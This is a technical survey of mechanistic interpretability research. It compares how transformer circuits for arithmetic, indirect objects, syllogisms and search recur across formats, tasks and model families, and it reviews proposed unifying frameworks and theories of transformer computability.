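In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied the weights of its heads and MLP blocks into a larger model and trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model became accurate at both tasks, using the inserted addition circuits for each. This shows that a model can build a new skill on an existing mechanism, but not that a model trained in the usual way would do so, since the researchers supplied a working circuit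 from the start.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse features to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large commercial model from Anthropic. According to a published review of the paper, the model adds with learned rules of thumb and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and raises the score of answers that end in 5. It is active in "36+59=" and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet.

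This feature covers only one pair of final digits, so the model needs many others to add arbitrary numbers, which fits the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described. But it seems to work wherever that pair comes up, including in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. A circuit study that used only prompts like "36+59=" couldn't detect that the feature also works in other contexts. A feature's activity alone doesn't show that it helps produce the answer, so the strongest test is to suppress it and see whether the year or the spreadsheet value changes as predicted.

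### A common format for intermediate results

In July 2026, Anthropic published a broader proposal, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that Claude models keep a small set of internal states that many different processes can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

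The researchers find these states with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change to the internal state would change the model's final state, at the current word and at later ones. Averaging these slopes over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. For an internal state h, the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

where W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final state into vocabulary scores. The result is a list of the words that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call the set of states that a few of these word directions can express the J-space.

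The researchers computed J once per layer from general text and used it in every experiment, without fitting it to any one task. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". The same kind of swap usually worked across 14 categories, including countries and animals.

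In another experiment, the model had to compute 3² − 2 internally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at later layers and then "seven".

The J-space typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. This effect is partly built into the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the words a model produces. The claim that the same states matter for reasoning is more surprising. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

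*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary posted on social media, describes a paper that tests one workspace across several kinds of task. In its example, once the word "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is evidence that the tasks share a format, which is a weaker claim than that they share an operation. Two tasks could store their intermediate results in the same format and still compute them with different components.

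Much useful processing also happens outside the workspace. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, it used the right tense although "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked when the events were set. The lens also mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to write. The search for lexical task heads has a similar limitation, because both methods read internal states as words.

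### Steps that recur in written reasoning

Models trained to reason at length often write out steps such as checking a result or backtracking (dropping an approach and trying another). The same phrases can appear in a geometry proof and a scheduling problem, but they don't show whether the same internal operation produces them. The simplest recurring step is looking up a rule. In the written deductions that Maltoni and Ferrara studied, a long problem becomes a series of similar lookups.

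Backtracking is harder to explain this way, because the model has to detect that its current approach is failing before it writes anything about the failure. The Jacobian lens does show states that track the model's own output. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When researchers wrote the beginning of a reply that went against the model's preferences, the lens showed "BUT".

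States like these could be involved in backtracking, but seeing them in one conversation doesn't show that they are a general operation. To test that, researchers would have to take the state just before a model backtracks in an algebra problem, insert it into a logic puzzle, and check whether the model abandons its approach there too. They would also need a control state of the same size, since any large disturbance might make a model start again.

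## How far a circuit carries over to new formats and other models

If a model has a general operation for addition, it should be able to add numbers whether they are written in digits (44 plus 22) or in words (forty-four plus twenty-two). In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same 2,000 sums in both formats. They then tested whether a model does better with words when it uses the same circuit as it does for digits.

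### The same sums in digits and in words

Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers, each with two or three digits. One problem is written "44 + 22 =" in digits, "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English, "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a" in Spanish and "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa" in Italian. The models come from six families and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They were given one solved example and had to answer immediately.

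For each format, de Varda and colleagues ran attribution patching on the MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. They paired each prompt with one that reverses every sign, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. Their metric compares the model's own answers to the two prompts. If a model answers 68 to the sum and 22 to the difference, the metric is the log-probability of 68 minus that of 22. The top 1% of neurons form the circuit. Researchers usually compare the right answer with a wrong one, but that metric works badly when the model is mostly wrong, because it finds the neurons that would have produced the right answer rather than the ones the model used.

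| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is 14 times the chance level. But with an overlap of 0.145, the English and digit circuits share only about a quarter of their neurons, and for Italian the share is about 13%. The models evidently don't use a single set of neurons for all four formats.

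In every model, English had the highest overlap and Italian the lowest, which matches the order of accuracy. This is limited evidence because there are only three verbal formats. The correlations across models are better evidence, although a generally stronger model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap without one causing the other. The comparison is also uneven because the digit circuit comes mostly from right answers and the Italian circuit mostly from wrong ones.

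### When the digit circuit is active

The predictions for individual problems are harder to dismiss. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the model's digit circuit and called the sum the loading. If the circuit had only three neurons, with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", the loading would be 0.35.

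Problems a model solved had higher loadings than those it got wrong. The relationship was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between right and wrong answers, so loading is a fairly weak signal of correctness.

Loading on the digit circuit predicts failure much better than success. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low. It rose with higher loading, but so did the uncertainty about whether the answer would be right. De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model will almost certainly fail if it doesn't engage the circuit, and may still fail for other reasons if it does.

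One such reason may be that the model misreads the numbers. Their method looks only at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model should already have read them. A model that misreads "veintidós" as 23 could add correctly from there and still give the wrong answer. The model can also make a mistake while writing the answer, which may take several tokens, and the circuit covers only the position before the first.

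Because attribution patching is an approximation, the researchers also patched the digit circuit directly. They ran the prompt with reversed signs, set the circuit's neurons to their values from the original prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the preference moved further on problems the model got right than on those it got wrong, and the difference was significant in 32. Patching random neurons from the same layers was much less predictive of whether the model got a problem right.

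The digit circuit predicts success in other formats mainly because models are good at problems written in digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues took equal-sized samples from all four formats, each with 80% right answers. A circuit built from any one format then predicted success in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A digit circuit built only from problems the model got wrong predicted almost nothing, though it was built from 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the circuit built from right answers.

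They also compared loading with simpler predictors in the same model. Two were probes, classifiers trained on 2,000 other digit problems to predict from the model's internal state whether it would answer correctly. Another was the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. Loading did at least as well as both probes in every verbal format. Entropy accounted for about as much of the variance in correctness as loading in English (11.9% against 11.0%), but clearly more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%).

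The probes were at a disadvantage because they were trained on digits and tested on words, although the circuit also comes from digits. Entropy is also far easier to compute because it needs no circuit. The argument for using loading is that it adds some information beyond entropy in all three formats and gives some indication of why the model is likely to fail.

De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works or when it should stop working, and they don't know what the neurons in the circuit compute. They suggest applying the same approach wherever a model is strong in one format and weak in another, such as Python and the much rarer OCaml. It is an open question whether a Python circuit would predict success in OCaml, and a program can go wrong in many more places than a short sum.

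### Stability within one task

A year earlier, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposed a way to compare a model's circuits across the parts of a single task. Sun reasons that a model that has learned a procedure should use it on inputs of any length, while a model that uses a different method for each length will eventually be given a length for which it has no method.

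Sun doesn't sort edges into those inside and those outside the circuit. Every edge gets a score:

c(e) = average over examples of [L(model without edge e) − L(full model)]

where L is the performance metric. The full set of scores is called a soft circuit. To compare two parts of a task, s and t, Sun ranks the edges by their scores in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Then

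stability = the lowest value, over the chosen ways of dividing the task, of the average ρ(c_s, c_t)

The average gives more weight to parts of the task that come up more often. Addition, for example, can be divided by number of digits or by whether the sum needs a carry. A model is stable only if its circuits stay similar under both divisions.

Sun split addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 parts, one for each combination of lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits. If circuits with ρ of at least 0.6 count as equivalent, the parts fall into roughly five groups. The model used clearly different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order doesn't change the answer. Its accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20%, and was generally higher when the longer number came first.

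The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 parts form one group, and most of the splits appear between 0.58 and 0.79. The five groups were still visible when Sun plotted the soft circuits without a threshold. How low a correlation must be to indicate a different method is still hard to say. Makou and colleagues found noticeably different edges even when they reran circuit discovery on the same kind of token.

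The second case study, on Boolean expressions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model phi-1.5, shows that a circuit should sometimes change with the format. In an expression containing only "not" and a truth value, parentheses don't matter, so "not (True)" and "not True" should need the same circuit. Phi-1.5 used different ones, and adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40%. When Sun added "and" to the expressions, parentheses could change the answer: "not True and False" is false, but "not (True and False)" is true. A good model ought to use different circuits for these expressions. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy held up.

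A difference between circuits accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. Sun responds that researchers must judge stability against what they already know about the task. That is reasonable for Boolean logic, but it limits how much the measure can predict on poorly understood tasks.

In the last case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had to judge sports statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla plays soccer. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning made them more accurate and more stable. The task has no obvious subtasks, so Sun split the examples at random into five groups, and acknowledges that this measures how much the circuit varies between samples rather than between real subtasks.

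Sun also accepts that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure, but still counts them as different. Sun argues that a model with several copies of one mechanism is more complex than it needs to be, and that simpler models tend to generalise better. That may be generally true, but the measure still cannot distinguish a duplicate mechanism from a new one.

### What "the same mechanism" means in another model

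Researchers can count shared components within one model because each component stays the same from prompt to prompt, but such a count is meaningless between two models. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives the example of a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of a small model, Pythia-14M, that connect adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from different random weights, we would have no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

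In Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, there are five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Positional | The components are in the same layer, or equally far through the network |
| Developmental | The components appear at the same point in training |
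| Relational | The components connect to the same kinds of other components |
| Configurational | The components' weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Matches on the other four make a claim of sameness more convincing and informative. Induction heads match well on four of the five axes. They do the same job in many models, appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and depend on a head that attends to the previous token. Trott knows of no study that tests them on the fifth.

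As a trial, Trott measured how strongly each head attends to the previous token in four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each. Heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training in nearly all runs. Their positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, for instance, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so this is good evidence about timing and position but doesn't show that the heads do the same job.

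### Heads that change jobs during training

An older study shows that a mechanism can persist even when the components that carry it out are replaced. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined how Pythia models perform four simple tasks, including Greater-Than and indirect object identification, over 300 billion tokens of training. Pythia's developers saved 154 versions of each model during training, so the researchers could look for circuits at many stages.

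Models of different sizes learned each task at roughly the same point in training. The heads involved appeared just before or together with the ability. Name Mover Heads, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but accuracy hardly changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 gradually lost its ability to promote the next item in a sequence, just as head 11.0 gained it.

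Tigges and colleagues checked whether the procedure changed along with the heads by measuring three steps of the indirect-object circuit: the input to the S-Inhibition Heads, their effect on the Name Movers, and the effect of the Name Movers and copy suppression heads on the output. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a repeated name, much like head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium. For each step, they removed the relevant heads and divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing every component that could have contributed.

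The shares stayed fairly steady from when the circuit formed to the end of training. Most were above 50%, and those for the heads acting on the output were above 70%. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, although the smallest model's circuit had no Duplicate Token Heads. This supports the claim that the procedure stays the same even when the particular heads change, but with a share of 50%, other routes could also matter a lot, and those might have changed.

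The researchers tested the procedure on only one task and only in the Pythia family, whose members share an architecture and a training set. They think harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may well show less consistency. Even in this test, larger models tended to have larger circuits.

### Comparing numbers in three model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, also finds agreement within model families and disagreement between them. The study asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. The partner prompts swapped the two numbers, which flips the correct answer between "Yes" and "No".

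In Qwen2.5-3B, patching two heads in layer 24 one at a time restored 37% and 20% of the difference between the prompts, and no other head restored more than 8%. In a plot of the model's internal states, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were separate after layer 24 but not before it, which suggests that these heads produce the signal. Adding a direction taken from either head's output shifted the model's answer in proportion to the amount added, and adding enough often reversed it. Both heads receive their most important input from the same earlier head.

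Three other Qwen models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, had one or two such heads each. In all four models, the strongest head was 61% to 67% of the way through the layers. In Trott's terms, the models match in function and relative position. Qwen3-1.7B also matches in relations, since one earlier head feeds its two main heads.

In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two kinds of prompt were already separate before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over many heads. Their scores support this for Gemma, whose top three heads restored 8%, 7% and 7%. The scores are less convincing for Llama, where the top head restored 23% and the next one 9%, a larger gap than in Qwen2.5-7B (22% and 13%). The better evidence that Llama differs is that the signal appears at about layer 13, before its strongest head in layer 15.

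The study can't establish exactly what differs between the model families. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have circuits that their tools can't isolate. The Llama and Gemma models were also trained to follow instructions, while the paper doesn't label the Qwen models that way, so training may account for some of the gap. Every question asked whether the first number was greater, so "greater" always went with "Yes", and the signal in the Qwen heads could represent either. Also asking "Is 1923 < 1987?" would separate the two.

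### Four tasks in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports even less agreement across three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, in this case 8 of 64.

For each task, Xu picked small groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. Some groups, such as the previous-token heads, aren't tied to any one task, but others are specific to one, such as Name Mover Heads for indirect objects or heads that look back at the start year for Greater-Than. As a control, Xu removed random heads from the same layers ten times. The table shows the group Xu names as the main one in each case, with the change in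 accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-Inhibition Heads, −32 | Name Mover Heads, −18 |
| Greater-Than | Heads for the start year, −69 | Heads for the start year, −1, with a smaller margin for the right answer | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next item in a sequence | Heads for the latest item, −38 | Heads for the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
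| Which city a named person lives in | Heads for the right city, after a correction, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu's main claim is that no two of these 12 cells have the same main group "at comparable effect size". Previous-token heads are the main group in five cells, so the claim depends on their effect sizes differing. In two of those cells, OLMo and OLMoE on the city task, the effect sizes are only six points apart, which many readers would call comparable.

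Several results in the table are also weak. In OLMoE on Greater-Than, the previous-token heads beat the heads for the start year by only 1.4 points. In the sequence task, OLMo's main heads are all in layer 0, where removing five random heads lowers accuracy by 58 points on average, so the 81-point loss from removing the main heads isn't very specific to them. The correction in the last row was necessary because the five heads Xu first chose for Pythia were interfering with the task, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, whatever the task.

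The row for indirect objects is the most persuasive. All three models rank the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but Pythia loses 82 points when the previous-token heads are removed, while OLMo gains 6 and OLMoE gains 26. General damage can't explain Pythia's loss, because the same removal doesn't change its Greater-Than accuracy. Removing OLMoE's S-Inhibition Heads leaves its accuracy unchanged but cuts the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, so measuring only accuracy would miss their effect.

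Xu writes that GPT-2 small doesn't solve the indirect-object task and prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The prompts or the scoring probably differed, but the discrepancy is still a reason to be careful with the comparison between models.

Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, perhaps because they need a stable way to route information between positions when each token passes through only a few blocks. The evidence is three tasks in one model, and the advantage on one of them is tiny. Xu calls this a starting hypothesis and predicts the same pattern in other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX. Each of the three models also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows whether OLMo would rely on S-Inhibition Heads again if it were retrained.

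Xu also seems to disagree with Tigges and colleagues about Pythia. Xu finds that removing the five strongest Name Mover candidates from Pythia 1B slightly improves its accuracy on indirect objects, while Tigges and colleagues attribute most of the effect in Pythia models of similar size to Name Movers and copy suppression heads. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small may explain part of the difference. When Xu removed the Name Mover candidates and the S-Inhibition Heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model began to prefer the wrong name. The late heads therefore matter in Pythia 1B, as Tigges and colleagues would expect, and the previous-token heads may supply information that they need. The studies also chose their heads differently, one by attention alone and the other by attention, copying behaviour and causal effect. Running both procedures on the same Pythia model would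 show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

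## Proposed frameworks for describing many tasks at once

Circuits are hard to compare when each study has its own names for the steps, its own way of finding components and its own standard for calling two mechanisms the same. Researchers have proposed several frameworks that would cover many tasks, but the proposals try to unify different things:

| What the framework offers | The question it answers | What would count against it |
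|---|---|---|
| A common vocabulary | What should we call the steps? | One label fits steps that work differently, or two researchers label the same step differently |
| A common procedure | How should we find and compare circuits? | Repeated runs disagree, or the procedure misses a difference that researchers planted |
| A common algorithm | Do models solve these tasks in the same way? | Internal states from one task don't work in another |
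| A theory of what transformers can compute or learn | Which tasks should be easy or hard? | "Easy" tasks that models fail, or "hard" tasks that they solve |

A framework that can describe many tasks doesn't necessarily show that transformers solve them the same way, or help predict how well they will perform. Similarly, chess notation can record any game, but it can't be used to show that two players follow the same strategy or to predict who will win.

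### A vocabulary of operations

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced an early common vocabulary in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They split each attention head into a query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it writes. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, hoping to find simple patterns that would carry over to larger models. Their main discovery was induction heads, which formed only in models with at least two attention layers. The vocabulary is an exact rewriting of the arithmetic inside a head, so it applies to any head in any task but doesn't predict which steps a model will use.

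In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) propose a research programme called AlgEval. It would identify a vocabulary of "algorithmic primitives", basic operations that should work in many domains, and study how models combine them, much as a grammar combines words. Their candidates include binding, copy suppression, duplicate detection and function vectors. The three-stage account of ABA puzzles would be a natural addition.

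The programme has five parts:

- a library of primitives, taken from computer science or from experiments
- a collection of simple tasks that need those primitives
- a library of the mechanisms that carry out each primitive, with tools for detecting them
- an analysis of how primitives combine, and whether the combinations recur across tasks and models
- interventions, such as removing a component, to check that a primitive does what researchers think it does

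Allowing one primitive to have several mechanisms is sensible, since Li and Webb found a network without attention heads that computed the same kind of abstract label as networks that had them.

Eberle and colleagues also think researchers should start with a hypothesis about the algorithm and then look for it inside the model. Rai and colleagues criticise the usual workflow as "hypothesis-driven", but they object to its assumption that a set of prompts shares one mechanism, so both groups could be right. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, a test of any single algorithm will give a misleading answer.

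### A search for search

The position paper's case study shows how difficult such a test can be. The prompt describes a building as a small tree of rooms, two steps deep, and the model answers a yes-or-no question about the route from the lobby to a goal room. Eberle and colleagues gave this task to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

They compared the models with two classic algorithms. Breadth-first search visits every room one step away before going further, while depth-first search follows one branch to its end and then tries the next. They supposed that each layer might carry out one step of the search. For each layer, they computed the inner product of the internal states for every pair of rooms and treated the pair with the highest value as the link visited there. They then compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either algorithm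 could explore the tree, counting a step as correct if it came in the right order, even if other steps came between.

On average, the sequence matched 18% of the steps in breadth-first search and 24% in depth-first search. The 70B model was no closer to either algorithm.

The attention results were more positive. In the 8B model, the last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one in 14 of 32 layers, and significantly less in three. Early and middle layers attended to links between pairs of rooms, attention to the goal room peaked in layers 13–14, and attention moved to the correct answer around layer 19. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model probably focuses on the path to the goal step by step, without searching exhaustively.

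That is plausible, but the evidence against the two algorithms is weak. The rooms with the most similar internal states need not be the ones the model is "visiting". From layer 4 onwards, the pattern of similarities changed smoothly, with scores above 0.95 between neighbouring layers, so there is little support for assuming one step per layer. The trained tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues did climb one link per layer, but it started from the goal, so it would match neither search from the lobby. The case study also examines attention and internal states without changing them, although interventions are part of the programme.

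One possible objection to the programme is that a library of primitives that can always grow is hard to refute. If a model doesn't match breadth-first or depth-first search, researchers can add whatever it does as a new primitive. Most of the proposed common vocabulary also still has to be written, and the size of a primitive isn't fixed. Eberle and colleagues leave open whether learning methods reported in transformers, such as temporal difference learning, are primitives or combinations of smaller ones.

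### Four roles and one syllogism

In August 2026, Aljaafari and Freitas proposed a much smaller vocabulary called Coherentist Probabilistic Compositionalism, which has four roles: alignment, unification, suppression and routing. They tested it on 15 models, more than most circuit studies cover.

Alignment ordinarily means matching one item with another, routing means moving information to where the model uses it, and suppression means lowering the score of a candidate answer. In logic, unification means making two expressions identical by filling in their variables. To unify "X is a parent of Tom" with "Ann is a parent of Y", we set X to Ann and Y to Tom.

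The syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which Kim and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium, is a good test of these terms.

| Role | What it would do on this prompt | What Kim and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Match the second B with the first | Induction heads mark the second B as a repeat |
| Unification | Treat the two Bs as one term, so that A leads through B to C | No separate step |
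| Suppression | Lower the score of B | Head 11.10 writes a signal against B, and later heads use it |
| Routing | Bring C to the end of the prompt | Later heads carry the contents of C's position to the last token |

Three of the roles fit well. Unification would make this a logical inference, but the circuit doesn't seem to need it, because outputting the term that appears only once gives the right answer. Adding an unrelated premise such as "All D are E" would make a better test, because C and E would then each occur once, but only C would follow from the premises about A.

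The early push towards B, which Kim and colleagues call long induction, also consists of alignment followed by routing, but it produces the wrong answer, which the rest of the circuit has to correct. "Alignment" therefore describes both the mistake and the first step of the correction, so the label explains nothing unless we know what the model matches and for what purpose.

The same problem arises between tasks. "Suppression" fits both head 11.10 and the S-Inhibition Heads in the indirect-object circuit, although they work differently. Other tasks may need operations that none of the words obviously describes. To compute 42 + 20 − 15, a model has to add and subtract the numbers as well as move them.

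The four roles are therefore best understood as a common vocabulary. To show that the tasks share an algorithm, researchers would have to take the state that fills a role in one task and use it successfully in another. The heads in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* failed a similar test even between prompts, although components the study didn't examine might contain a state that does transfer.

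### Circuits as logical rules

*From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) proposes a formal way to decide whether one finding is a special case of another, which would make loose labels matter less. The method describes each previously discovered circuit in two ways. The Causal Functional Signature records what the components do, based on causal attribution scores and the roles of the tokens involved. The architectural signature is a set of logical rules about how the circuit is built.

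Inductive logic programming learns those rules by searching for a hypothesis that generalises from training data and background knowledge (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2026, *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*). Given a list of parents and grandparents, for example, it could learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Aljaafari and colleagues build their rules from properties that don't depend on a model's size. One such property might be "in the last third of the layers", which makes sense in any model, unlike "in layer 24".

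They compare rules by θ-subsumption. One rule subsumes another if we can rename its variables so that all its conditions appear in the other rule. Here are two invented rules:

- Rule 1: a circuit is of type T if it contains a head H that feeds a head K.
- Rule 2: a circuit is of type T if it contains a head P that feeds a head Q, and Q is in the last third of the layers.

If we replace H with P and K with Q, the condition in rule 1 appears in rule 2. Every circuit that satisfies rule 2 therefore also satisfies rule 1, so rule 1 is more general. Two rules are equivalent if each subsumes the other in this way. Two laboratories could use this test to check whether they have found the same kind of circuit, even if one studied a much larger model.

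The functional signatures showed different strategies for different types of task, including copying by attention heads and binding by MLP blocks. The learned rules separated circuits by structure much better than two simpler methods. One was a graph kernel, which scores how similar two graphs are, and the other compared lists of numerical features. Aljaafari and colleagues also report that the rules transfer between model sizes and families.

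This framework provides a common vocabulary and a procedure for comparison, and it is more precise than a list of roles. The main objection is that the rules can only be as good as the circuits. Makou and colleagues found 75 token-copying circuits that looked different but did the same job, so a method that distinguishes structures well may separate circuits that share a mechanism. Conversely, in at least one Gemma model, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects contained exactly the same components, so rules about which components are present couldn't distinguish them. The functional signatures might help in both cases because they describe what the components do.

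Cropper and colleagues point out that many logically equivalent hypotheses exist for the same data, so two groups could learn rules that look different from the same circuits. Subsumption detects many of these equivalences but can miss implications between rules that refer to themselves. For example, "climb one link, then repeat" implies "climb two links, then repeat" but doesn't subsume it. This would matter for multi-step reasoning, where the procedure often consists entirely of repeating a step.

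### Procedures for finding mechanisms

The three-step routine that Conmy and colleagues wrote down is already a common procedure. Laboratories that use it with the same settings can compare their results more easily, but they also share its errors. For example, any of them would merge two mechanisms if its dataset mixed them. Data-driven circuit discovery tries to correct this error by sorting the prompts before looking for circuits, but it makes no claim about what the mechanisms are.

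In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal about how researchers draw conclusions. They argue that interpretability, like neuroscience, gets stuck when moving from observations to mechanisms. They offer five principles, arranged as a procedure that researchers repeat, so that findings about single models can accumulate. The resulting mechanisms should be precise enough to suggest hypotheses about the world outside the model, which would need evidence from outside interpretability.

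A good procedure can be valid even if models share no mechanisms, so it is the safest kind of unification but also the least informative about how models reason. Procedures also need testing, ideally on models whose mechanism the researchers already know, as Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule networks.

### Algorithms that recur

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* makes the stronger claim that models converge on the same algorithm. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour, so a study of one trained network may describe accidents of its training. The paper introduces a method that looks for a "core", a small subspace of the model's internal states that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs in independently trained models. It then tries to recover the algorithm the core carries out, in settings that range from artificial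 tasks to large pretrained models.

Comparing subspaces avoids the problem of matching heads between models, since a subspace can recur even when different heads write to it. But a core that recurs across models on one task is evidence only about that task, and doesn't show that two tasks share an algorithm. Some cores may also recur only because every model that solves a task must represent the answer before producing it. A subspace that holds only the answer would therefore be necessary, sufficient and present in every such model. To be evidence of a shared algorithm, a core has to contain the intermediate steps.

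*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that many tasks in one model share a format for intermediate results, but it does not claim that they share an algorithm.

### Seven theories and one set of tasks

Another approach is to study which problems a transformer can solve at all, without analyzing its circuits. Such a theory takes a formal description of a task and predicts whether the task is easy or hard for transformers as the inputs get longer. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven such theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

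| Theory | How it models a transformer | A task it predicts to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head attends to exactly one earlier position, which is enough to track order but not to count in cycles | Majority: are most of the bits 1? |
| AC⁰ | A fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that respond when a weighted sum passes a threshold | Reachability: does a path connect two nodes of a graph? |
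| C-RASP | A program that moves information only by counting earlier positions with some property | Index: what is the item at position *i*? |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds | Reachability |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles) | A short summary of the first part of the input, plus a few tokens looked up from it | Majority |
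| Sensitivity | Training struggles if changing single bits of the input often changes the answer | Parity |

The first six concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Only Sensitivity concerns what training is likely to find. For a function f of n bits, average sensitivity is

as(f) = average over all inputs x of the number of bits in x whose reversal changes f(x)

A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change its output if reversed, averaged over all inputs. For nine-bit inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of 9, because reversing any bit changes the parity. The average is about 2.5 for majority, because a single bit matters only when the vote is close, and about 0.04 for "are all the bits 1?" The theory predicts that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, as it does for parity. It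 applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits.

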